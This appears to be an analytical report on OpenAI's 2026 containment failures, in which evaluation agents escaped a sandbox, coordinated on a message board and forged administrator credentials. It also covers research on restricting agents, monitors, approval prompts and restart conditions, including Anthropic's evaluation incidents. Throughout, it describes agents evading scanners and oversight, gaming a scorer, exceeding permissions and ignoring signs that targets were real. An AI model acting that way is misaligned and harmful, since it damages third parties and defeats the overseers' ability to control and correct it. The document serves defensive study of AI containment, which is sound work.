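OpenAI says those leading the response on 5 July did not know about the message board, although the internal team had seen an agent using it in late May and responders had identified it again on 27 June. OpenAI is still reviewing how this information did not reach the people who designed the restriction.

Without it, they had good reason to treat the incident as an ordinary break-in. They had found an unauthorised administrator account and strange software on a server, and they removed both and fixed the vulnerability. OpenAI's view of the later attack changed in a similar way. The company writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the attack "primarily as a security issue". It now attributes the attack to models that, when tasks were hard, turned to misaligned strategies,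 meaning ones that went against what the company wanted.

Responders might plausibly have chosen a different restriction if they had known, though this is a guess. To keep agents apart, they might have given each run its own copy of the store or made the store read-only. To keep agents off the internet, they might have filled the store with approved packages and then disconnected it from outside networks. Either change would have made some research harder. A separate firewall would have protected better against an unknown flaw, because an agent that took over the store would still have had to get past the firewall.

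OpenAI states that agents used a separate, previously unknown flaw after the rebuild, that the response leaders did not recognize the board's significance, and that the model had trained while the earlier board existed. METR's transcripts confirm that agents built and used a new board. It is an inference that the restriction would have worked if it had cut off the store entirely, and a weaker inference that better-informed responders would have cut it off.

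#### The dispute over foreseeability

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The suit alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped before the attack. An OpenAI spokesperson replies in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

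No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI's own account supports the claim about missed signs. It gives less support to the claim that the company could have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face in particular, since in May and June staff had seen agents only leave notes, reach the internet and scan OpenAI's own network. But even without predicting the victim, responders had enough reason to check that the new store would stop the agents, because they knew agents had repeatedly reached the internet without permission.

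### The second containment

The alert that led to the second containment came at 12:03 on 19 July, but responders did not begin stopping ExploitGym until 17:37, about five and a half hours later. Agents did much of their damage to OpenAI's own systems in that time. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool's sensors. They also took control of a machine that the store ran on and gained administrator access to the group of servers it belonged to. Three minutes before responders began stopping the runs, agents solved one of the test's tasks by writing a working exploit for it.

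On the same day, in a separate run, agents based on a different internal model found files that earlier agents had left in the store. These included the signing key used to mark the store's administrator credentials as genuine, and code for making new credentials. Anyone who could reach that part of the store could read the files without logging in. The agents used them to create a new administrator credential, and the store accepted it.

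The reuse shows that removing accounts and revoking credentials would not have been enough, because an agent with the signing key could make another credential. OpenAI would also have had to replace the key and find every copy of it, along with every place where agents might have stored similar material. Stopping only the model mainly responsible for the attack would not have solved the problem either, because the agents that reused the key ran on a different one.

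The second containment proceeded roughly in this order:

1. **Stopping the evaluation.** On 19 July, responders began ending the active ExploitGym runs and disabling the test. By the next day, OpenAI had blocked new ones from starting anywhere in its research environment.
2. **Removing what agents had built.** In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six sets of containers that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories in the store that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made. They also blocked two of the routes that agents had used to gain control.
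3. **Denying outbound access.** Later that day, OpenAI cut the research environment's private links to its web cache and at first denied outbound access to every workload. It also prevented anyone from creating new public entry points to the environment, as agents had done the day before, and required all workloads to run inside small virtual machines.
4. **Removing the store.** OpenAI blocked the research environment's access to the package store and then took the store out of the environment completely.
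5. **Shutting down the models.** By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the research model's family and locked away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it.

Responders also wiped machines they knew agents had compromised and began rebuilding the affected servers, database and storage. OpenAI moved the model family's weights into restricted storage, deleted the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. In an update to its first statement on 28 July, OpenAI said it had closed the main model to researchers. But staff found the last version in use a day after that update, so the reported shutdown had been incomplete.

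In its first few hours, this response was much like the one on 5 July, but on a larger scale. Responders removed unauthorised accounts and closed particular routes. The important change came later on 20 July, when OpenAI stopped trying to make the store safe for agents and removed their access to it. Without access, agents couldn't exploit even unknown flaws in the store.

| | First containment | Second containment |
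|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Paused, then resumed within two days | Stopped and blocked |
| Package store | Rebuilt, with fewer permitted requests | Removed from the research environment |
| Outbound access | Still possible through the store | Denied to all workloads at first |
| Main model | Remained in use | Shut down, with its weights locked away |

METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol available to customers, with the safeguards it had switched off for the evaluation turned on. In the second containment, OpenAI completely stopped one model and one test, and narrowed permissions for much of the other work.

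It is harder to say whether the stricter limits would have held on their own. OpenAI changed the network, the store, the test and the models within a few days, so nobody can tell which change mattered most. It also shut down the main model, so the new network rules were never tested against the agents that had got past the old ones. OpenAI says its own security testers have since attacked the new environment, and it has set further conditions for restarting work. Such tests are better evidence than a few weeks without an escape, which is what one would expect while the agents aren't running.

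The best argument for the second containment is that it depended less on OpenAI knowing how agents would try to escape. The first would work only if responders had found every important flaw. Denying outbound access and removing the store gave agents fewer programs to exploit, and a mistake in one measure was less likely to undo the others. The second containment also stopped useful work, which is why OpenAI warned from the start that strict controls would slow its research.

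### Whether better monitoring would have changed the outcome

OpenAI was not monitoring the models' written reasoning during these evaluations, although it had done so for many of its main training runs and most of its internal coding agents.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because many of the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI gives no exact time for the page. The first breach came at 04:38 on 11 July, so the page could have come as late as just before 04:38 on 10 July. By then, agents had been on the internet for up to two days, had taken over the application on Modal and had used another company's storage. A page that late would have protected Hugging Face but come too late for the others.

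An alert would also have helped only if responders had acted on it. Responders who received one on 27 June identified the evaluation, the message board and the route through the network, but let the run continue. On 19 July, they took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule addresses both the inaction and the delay better than an earlier alert alone would.

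Even if staff had been paged on 9 July, they could have closed the latest hole and restarted the agents, as they had earlier that week, instead of stopping them. That would have left the store within reach of agents that were still trying to exploit it. To change the outcome, the alert would have needed to show that a large group of agents was cooperating, so that responders could see why another patch might not be enough.

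### Limits of the outside investigation

METR and Redwood Research provide the best independent evidence about the agents, but they studied only part of the case. OpenAI chose the period they reviewed, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts they saw date from 7 July or later, and only one is from before the rebuild. Their review did not cover the earlier training runs, the break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's planned repairs, the effectiveness of its safeguards or the quality of its response.

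Their findings therefore confirm what agents did after the first restriction, but not how OpenAI designed it or whether the second one worked. METR relies on OpenAI's word, for example, that the rebuild erased the old message board. METR also did not check the claims in OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated its key findings.

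OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes this. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000 for the analysis. It also acknowledges that wanting to keep companies willing to invite investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

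The agents that did most of the investigators' reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They often accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which may have made its conduct seem more innocent. METR saw no sign that the reading agents lied but could not rule it out. The counts of agents on the board are probably more reliable than the accounts of why agents acted, because METR could trace messages to the agents that wrote them.

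Some facts that would help explain the failure are not public. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents. METR describes the main instructions, including the limit on which weakness an agent could use, but readers cannot check how clearly the prompt stated that limit or whether it mentioned the store.

The second containment also limited what the investigators could learn. OpenAI had locked away the main model, so the investigators could not question it or run new experiments with it, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. An experiment could have tested the same model in a sealed copy of the old environment under different restrictions, such as a read-only store or a separate store for each run. Without such an experiment, the evidence shows that the first restriction failed, but not how much stricter it needed to be.

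## How restricted agents behave and what the restriction costs

On 8 May 2026, the agent that tried to fetch online documents through OpenAI's package store had no permitted way to finish its spreadsheet, though OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. The agent reasoned for a long time before it turned to the store, one of the few tools it could use.

Restricting an agent can lead to more unexpected tool use. A responder who cuts off its internet access usually leaves its assignments unchanged, and the agent may be unable to complete some of them with its remaining permissions. Some agents will stop and report this, but a persistent one may look for a workaround and do something worse than whatever led to the restriction.

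### What agents do when a tool fails

Coding agents in everyday use also look for workarounds when an action fails. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which a report failed to upload to a company drive and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In an example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens.

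*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar tendency in 544 simulated scenarios. Each offers three ordinary tools and three with more power than the task needs, and any of the six can complete the task. To change an employee's manager, for instance, an agent can use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error. Six of the 11 models used a more powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios before trying all the ordinary ones, while three did so in less than 10%.

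Failures made GPT-5.2 more likely to choose a powerful tool. It chose one straight away in five scenarios, in 13 after trying one ordinary tool, and in 35 after trying two.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models and removed the errors for three of them. The small model Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios without errors, and turned to one too early in 56.6% of scenarios with them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. This was safe, but the model completed only 19.9% of the tasks, even though a second call to any ordinary tool would have worked.

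Retrying is the right response to a temporary error but not to a removed permission. If the harness returns the same vague error for both, the agent can't tell which one occurred.

### What the unsolved tasks show

OpenAI's figures from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack suggest that hard tasks had a similar effect. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

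(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47

The correlation is strong, but it has more than one possible cause. Agents may have gone to the board because they had run out of legitimate ideas. But agents that haven't solved their tasks also run longer, which gives them more time to find the board. Task difficulty also explains joining the board better than it explains the attack, because according to METR, the agents attacked mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. A task that no model has solved may also still be solvable.

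Participation also rose with reasoning effort, the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed an agent to do. This is somewhat better evidence of cause because OpenAI set the effort levels itself, but OpenAI doesn't say whether agents at different levels had the same mix of tasks. Extra reasoning also gives an agent more time to explore and more chances to persist, so the result doesn't separate the two. Neither figure shows what the agents would have done if someone had told them they could stop.

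*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested persistence in 97 workplace scenarios where an agent could fully complete its task only by breaking a rule, for example by making a payment that lacked a required signature. Everyone who could approve an exception was away, so the only acceptable outcome was to stop and report. In some runs, the harness included an instruction not to leave the work unfinished and sent the agent back to the task up to six times if it stopped early.

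Across 12 open models, this pressure raised the share of runs in which the agent broke a rule in a company document from 32.2% to 43.6%. The models did the same tasks with and without the pressure, so this is good evidence that the pressure caused the increase. Under pressure, the rate ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. The rule had appeared in a tool's output before 98.3% of the violations, so agents had rarely overlooked it. In a sample of violations, agents most often broke the rule by taking an emergency option after the normal one was blocked.

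The experiment shows the effect that instructions to persist can have. OpenAI's models had also learned persistence in training, and the effect of that training may be larger or smaller.

### Telling the agent what it has lost

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent which permissions it no longer has, and the task instructions seem to be the best place to do so. Lee and colleagues found that when the user stated the same rule in the request, agents broke it in 4.7% of runs without pressure and 8.5% with it. Both rates are far lower than those for rules in documents, so updating only the company's policy page may change the agent's behaviour very little.

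The agent also needs a useful message when it tries something forbidden. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five Qwen models on customer-service requests in retail, air travel and telecoms, while a program outside the model checked each tool call against written rules. The study compared a bare refusal, which said only that the call had not run, with an explained refusal, which also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange first.

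| | Tasks completed | Runs in which a judge model saw a broken rule |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 72.7% | 9.7% |
| Bare refusal | 68.9% | 5.6% |
| Explained refusal | 70.9% | 6.5% |

When refusals included an explanation, agents repeated fewer blocked calls and found a permitted way to carry out 48 blocked actions, compared with 34 after bare refusals. The effect on task completion is less certain. Four models completed more tasks with explanations, but the largest completed fewer, and each task ran only once per condition, so the overall difference of two points could be due to chance.

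Many of these refusals were also easy to fix, since an agent that had forgotten to ask the customer could go back and ask. If responders have permanently removed a permission, an explanation can only help the agent choose another permitted method or stop. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) studies a situation closer to this, though it compares a refusal with no refusal. Agents had to answer questions whose answers were not in the documents they could search. With an ordinary search tool, two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 24.4% of the time on average. When the tool refused instead of returning irrelevant passages, they declined 83.7% of the time. An instruction in the prompt raised the rate to only 32.3%.

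Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 showed the opposite pattern. The tool's refusal raised their rate from 1.4% to 3.2%, while the prompt raised it to 17.3%. Responders who don't know which message an agent will follow should put the restriction in both the prompt and the tool's refusal.

The two messages also have to agree. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), Claude Code agents had to check the free disk space on a server that displayed a notice telling agents to stay out. Some refused even when the prompt said the owner had authorised the check, because they gave the server's notice more weight. An outdated notice could stop legitimate work in the same way.

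*KAIJU* (2026), which describes a harness that returns only generic errors, argues that explaining a refusal is a security risk because the agent can use the reason to find out where the limits lie, then rephrase its command or try another tool. This is a serious concern if the limit is a filter that looks for certain words. It matters much less if responders have revoked a credential, because knowing why the credential fails doesn't make it work again. A refusal can also name the forbidden action and suggest an alternative without revealing how the filter recognises that action.

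When Anthropic's Claude Code refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and refers the decision to a person. If nobody is available, it ends the run.

### Making it acceptable to stop

An agent can follow an instruction to stop only if the harness lets it. Responders should remove any mechanism that sends the agent back to work whenever it stops early, and any instruction to continue until the task is finished, which many standard prompts include. Both work against the restriction. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, half of the runs that broke a rule only under pressure did so before the harness had sent the agent back to work, so removing that mechanism alone would have prevented at most half of these violations.

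Those agents could report a problem only by ending their work. An agent that can ask for help and continue with other tasks loses less by admitting that it is stuck. Raftari's scope manifest includes this option, but nobody has yet shown how much it would reduce attempts to get around a restriction.

Responders can also avoid giving the agent impossible tasks. *Permission Denied* describes a check for this in tests of coding agents. The researchers run a known solution under the strictest policy. If it fails, they try to write another that follows the policy. If the policy forbids something the task requires, they mark the task as blocked by design so the failure doesn't count against the agent.

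Most workplace tasks have no reference solution, but a team can use records of completed work to check whether the agent can still do a task with its remaining permissions. If last month's invoices required a website that the agent can no longer reach, someone should take similar invoices out of its queue. This check is harder at the scale of AI training. OpenAI says unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it difficult to ensure that every training task has a legitimate solution.

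Training can also make an agent less likely to stop. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, gained full control of the machine and changed the time. It received a reward, and OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs that produced the main model in the July attack.

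Search-R1, another agent in *Search Engines Never Say No*, received training rewards only for exact answers, never for an honest "unknown". As a result, it declined to answer in fewer than 1% of cases, even when the search tool refused.

To see how a reward for stopping might help, suppose that breaking a restriction always completes the task. It earns 1 point if nobody notices and loses 1 point if someone does, which happens with probability d. Stopping earns s points. Stopping then pays better on average if:

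s > 1 − 2d

The trainers have to catch more than half of the violations if stopping earns nothing, and more than 40% if it earns 0.2 points. But with the 0.2-point reward, an agent would also do better by stopping whenever its chance of solving the task honestly was below 20%, so a large reward would teach it to give up on difficult work. Trainers could reduce this problem by giving the reward only on tasks they know to be impossible.

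Yang and colleagues trained models with a related reward, which was highest for finishing with ordinary tools and gave partial credit to agents that failed but had not used a powerful tool unnecessarily. After this training, Qwen3-8B's rate of unnecessary use of powerful tools fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little change in its general abilities. Another Qwen model, trained to refuse harmful requests, refused far more of them, but its unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

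OpenAI plans to train models to be more honest about possible failures and to penalise unsafe behaviour in more of its training. It has not published results showing how much these changes reduce attempts to get around restrictions.

### The cost in completed tasks

Even an agent that accepts every restriction will complete less work if it needs the permissions it has lost. In a second set of tests, Sankar and colleagues made agents read-only, so they could look up a customer's records but not change them. Attacks through malicious requests succeeded 5.9% of the time instead of 57.9%, but the agents completed only 12.5% of legitimate tasks instead of 53.1%, a drop of about three-quarters. In telecoms, where the legitimate tasks required no changes, the agents completed as many as before.

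The loss in task completion also depends on how the system decides what to block. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that one design reduced task completion by 1.6 percentage points and another by up to 36.3. They created 600 office tasks in which agents could prepare something but had to leave the final action to the user. For example, the agents could draft a referral letter but not fax it. None of the tasks involved an attacker. The researchers tested six combinations of models, with agents working alone, as equals or under supervisors.

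Without added control, groups with supervisors completed 97.1% of the tasks on average but took an action the user had reserved in 11.7%. Groups of equals completed 86.1% and took a reserved action in 0.7%. Supervisors restated the task when they passed it on and often left out what the user had reserved.

The researchers then tried two controls. The first checks every tool call against rules derived from the user's original request. In the second, each agent passes the rules on with the task and may tighten them first, but not loosen them. The second control stopped every unauthorised action, while the first let a few through. But agents using the second tightened the rules too far because they couldn't predict what the next agent would need. At worst, the second control blocked 54.5% of the calls the tasks required, compared with 3.5% for the first.

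The figures of 1.6 and 36.3 points exaggerate the difference between the designs, because the first is an overall result and the second is the worst result for any combination of models. At its worst, the first design changed completion by 4.5 points, which is still much less than 36.3. But the test left out the time people would spend on approvals, because the system automatically approved every confirmation request.

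For an agent that delegates work, the results favour keeping the restriction in one place outside the agents and checking each call against it.

### Elastic least privilege

A fixed restriction has to cover every task the agent might do, so it will often be too tight for one task and too loose for the next. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes a more flexible arrangement, in which an agent starts with a few permissions and can borrow others, up to a limit its owner has set. Each borrowed permission expires after a fixed time and uses part of a budget that slowly refills. If the budget reaches zero, the system revokes everything the agent has borrowed.

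The cost per minute depends on three things:

cost = s × the sum of (h × w) over all borrowed permissions

Here w is the power of a permission, which the paper sets at 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The surcharge h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier s rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, private data and a way to send information out. It is 1.5 when the agent has one of the three and 3 when it has two. The system refuses the third whatever the budget.

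In the paper's example, a coding agent needs to repair a public project after reading public comments, which count as untrusted input. Read access to the code costs 1.5 units a minute. Read and write access together cost 12 units a minute, because the two permissions have a combined power of 4 and writing to a public project brings the agent closer to the forbidden combination. Borrowing both for 20 minutes would cost 240 units. An agent that reads first, borrows write access only when it is ready to write, and returns both permissions early spends 93 units and holds write access for six minutes.

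A refusal could help a restricted agent because it includes the reason and any alternative that would use less of the agent's budget. If the agent needs more than its budget allows, it can ask the owner. The system groups such requests, so in one example the owner sees one suspicious request for 22 private code repositories instead of 22 separate prompts.

The numbers come from an illustrative simulation, and nobody has tested the complete system. The system can count only the permissions it has issued itself. If an agent finds a token in a file, its reachable authority R(P) grows, but the budget doesn't change, even when the agent uses the token. The budget also limits how long an agent holds a permission, but not how much harm the agent can do in a few seconds.

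Parkinson and colleagues tested one part of the idea by showing agents each tool's type of access and a cost from 1 to 10, without enforcing a budget. With these labels, one large model, Qwen3.5-397B, used powerful tools too early in 19.1% of scenarios, down from 38.4%. But it often tried all the ordinary tools once and then used a powerful one anyway. The share of tasks it completed without any powerful tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%. When the researchers also told it to prefer tools with fewer permissions and retry them after an error, the share reached 51.1%. Labels can therefore support an instruction to use fewer permissions, but they are a poor substitute for an enforced limit.

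### Approval prompts and automatic review

Responders can also leave a permission in place and require a person to approve each use. This lets the agent do more of its work than removing the permission would, but it relies on people reading the requests. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests, and in August it reported 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless.

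Anthropic found stronger evidence in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks. It replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had already handled 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

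Anthropic's alternative is to have a second model review the agent's actions. This model blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action.

In Anthropic's March tests, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the missed cases, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. At that rate, a session with 100 independent calls would have a 33% chance of at least one mistaken block. Mistaken blocks are tolerable at that rate if the agent can try another method, but not if every block ends the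 session.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, and still advises people to personally review important changes to live systems. Automatic review could leave them more time to do so. People also seem to pay more attention to larger decisions, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual requests.

Neither kind of approval is a good substitute for removing a permission that the agent has misused and doesn't need. Suppose the reviewer catches 89% of attempts, independently of one another. An agent that tries 20 times has a 90% chance of getting at least one through. If the harness stops it after three refusals in a row, the chance falls to about 30%. If responders have revoked the only credential that allows the action, every attempt fails.

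## Conditions for giving access back

OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July 2026, after its responders had closed the escape routes they knew about. Agents found another within about a day. Closing the known routes was a reasonable first aim for containment, but it didn't show that the evaluations were safe to resume.

Restoring an agent's access needs a separate decision from cutting it. Responders who can't tell whether an alert is real may cut access first and investigate later. Once they have contained the agent, they have more time, so if they still don't know what went wrong, they have a reason to wait before restoring access.

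### Who may approve a restart

In August 2026, OpenAI said it still had to settle who was in charge of certain decisions, including restoring access. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of safety leaders from across the company, makes recommendations to management, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. OpenAI says its repairs after the July incident went through this process, but it does not say that either body has to approve an individual restart.

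The people who run a workload know best what it needs, but a delay also hurts them most. Even reviewers with no stake in the work can clear it too quickly. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about training tasks as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for too long. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

For the invoice agent described earlier, the finance team could list the operations the agent needs back, and the security team could test what each operation would let the agent reach. Both teams should have to approve the restart.

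### Which permissions return first

A permission can bring back more than its name suggests. If P is the set of permissions the agent has now and p is the one it would regain, the approver has to check everything the agent could then bring about:

R(P ∪ {p}) ∩ H = ∅

Suppose the invoice agent has lost both email and access to suppliers' tax numbers. The team could safely restore either permission alone, but an agent with both could email the numbers to a stranger. If the team tests each permission separately on Monday and restores email that afternoon, the test of tax-number access is already out of date because the agent can now send email.

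It makes sense to first restore the permissions whose misuse staff could undo. They would usually restore read access before write access, and access to internal destinations before external ones. Restoring one permission at a time also helps investigators, since a team that restores five on the same day won't know which one led to the next problem.

Some permissions shouldn't be restored. The invoice agent never needed to change bank details, so a month of good behaviour is no reason to let it do so again.

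### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI has described pausing a model it built to work alone for very long periods, then returning it to limited use. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, when a limited group of staff began to see it act outside its instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives two main examples of this behavior.

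In the first, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, the company's chat service, but the contest's rules call for submissions on GitHub. The model followed the contest's rules. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published its method. Earlier models had given up on the submission at that point.

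OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record entries cite it. The disclosure did little harm, but taking away the model's access could not undo it.

In the second example, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked an access credential, the model disguised the credential. It said openly, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

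Controls that judge one action at a time can miss this kind of behaviour, because each step may look acceptable even if nobody would have approved the result. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and made four changes before returning it:

- **Tests built from the incidents:** Staff turned the failures they had seen into new evaluations. OpenAI found that models which did better on them also behaved more safely in real use.
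- **Further training:** The company's models remembered instructions less well during long runs, so it trained this model to retain them.
- **Monitoring of whole sequences:** A monitor follows everything the model has done in a session and looks for signs that it is getting around a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user.
- **User control:** Users can inspect the model's actions and the monitor's interventions more easily. If they think an alert is false, they can let the session continue.

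OpenAI tested the monitor by rerunning a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that everything they missed was of low severity, but it doesn't give a rate.

The missed actions included logging into other running machines without a good reason and trying unsuccessfully to do the same with other employees' machines. In another case, the model issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on its machine, and the outcome was mild only because the command timed out. An approver who judged attempts instead of outcomes might have wanted more work before the model returned.

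OpenAI also warns that the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in the reruns. If the model behaves well in a rerun, the monitor has nothing to catch, so the rerun shows little about whether the monitor works.

By 20 July, limited access had been back for several weeks, and OpenAI had not seen the model seriously circumvent the safeguards in that time. On the day it published this, OpenAI discovered that its agents might have been responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Those agents had been taking an evaluation without comparable monitoring. The evidence that justified restoring monitored access for staff could not justify running persistent models elsewhere without monitoring.

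Letting the user resume a paused session makes sense when most pauses are false alarms. It makes less sense when the monitor suspects a serious breach, because the user wants the task finished and may not understand the risk. Under OpenAI's later rules, the most severe alerts in research go to safety, security and research teams.

### What Anthropic found in 141,006 runs

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether Claude had also reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be closed. Anthropic found the first suspicious transcripts that day and then stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found three incidents across six runs.

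All three began with exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests, supplied the environment. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open.

| Model | Runs | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
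|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Broke into a company whose web domain matched the fictional target's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data | Recognised in every run that the system was real, but did not stop |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials stolen from a security company | Suspected that it was on the real internet, then decided that it was still in a simulation |
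| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026, which it treated as proof that someone had staged the environment. The package stayed online for about an hour before the registry's security systems removed it.

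On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular and two of the three affected organisations about the intrusions. Neither organisation had noticed them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published its account. The newest model behaved best, but the models faced different situations, and Anthropic cautions against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated cases.

The small number of bad runs creates a problem for anyone deciding on a restart. Six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, 1,000 test runs would have only about a 4% chance of showing the problem even once:

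1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^1,000 ≈ 4%

To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below r, a tester needs roughly 3/r independent runs without a failure. For a rate of one in 23,500, that is about 70,000 clean runs. The calculation is only a guide, because Anthropic's runs covered different models and environments, and a model can't reach the internet from a properly closed environment. But it shows why a few hundred clean runs are weak evidence against a rare failure. The operator also needs containment that holds when the model misbehaves, and monitoring that covers every run.

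The past record has to be complete as well, which it was not in Anthropic's first review.

### The terms on which Anthropic restarted

By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed most of the work it had stopped. It concluded that it had relied too heavily on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, and it added others before restarting.

One safeguard was a classifier, a program that checks an agent's actions for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity tests into stronger isolation and had unreleased models attack the software that enforces that isolation.

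Automated monitors then searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations. They found no case in which a model had broken out of Anthropic's own sandbox software to reach outside systems. They also found configuration mistakes that models had used, though none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Anthropic was still correcting these mistakes when it announced that internal evaluations were running again, and was relying on the other layers to contain any it hadn't yet fixed.

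Outside organisations had to accept a set of practices before they could resume testing unreleased models with reduced safeguards:

- The test runs in a hardened sandbox without internet access, and its only outside connection is to the model. The keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox.
- Testers check this configuration before every evaluation.
- The model first tries to escape under close human supervision, with no internet access and instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Ideally, this happens inside a second sandbox.
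- Testers confirm that the task has a legitimate solution.
- The prompt states the scope as instructions, and a live monitor ends any run that goes beyond it.

Having the tested model attack the sandbox is a good idea because a weaker model might miss a flaw that a stronger one would later find. Anthropic recommends doing this at length, since an evaluation may run thousands of times. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester will consider whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its declared scope. The UK AI Security Institute made a similar change by requiring staff to justify internet access each time.

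Training restarted more slowly. Anthropic had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks that models train on. It built a second version of the classifier for these environments, designed so that training wouldn't reward a model for evading it.

| Work | Status on 31 August | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Internal cybersecurity evaluations | Resumed | Classifier, transcript checks and stronger isolation |
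| External evaluations of unreleased models | Resumed | The partner's agreement to the new practices |
| Most reinforcement learning | Resumed | Modified classifier in the higher-risk environments |
| Some high-risk training environments | Paused | Manual review |
| Other high-risk training environments | Paused | An updated classifier |

### How OpenAI restarted its research

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it restored a limited, more secure way to run code fairly quickly. It then decided workload by workload what else could resume.

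Each restart came with limits on the environment, the network and the prompt, as well as monitoring and review. OpenAI did not automatically clear even its lower-risk cybersecurity evaluations. It gave safety and alignment research priority for moving to the new environments, which makes sense because that research could help OpenAI decide whether other work should return.

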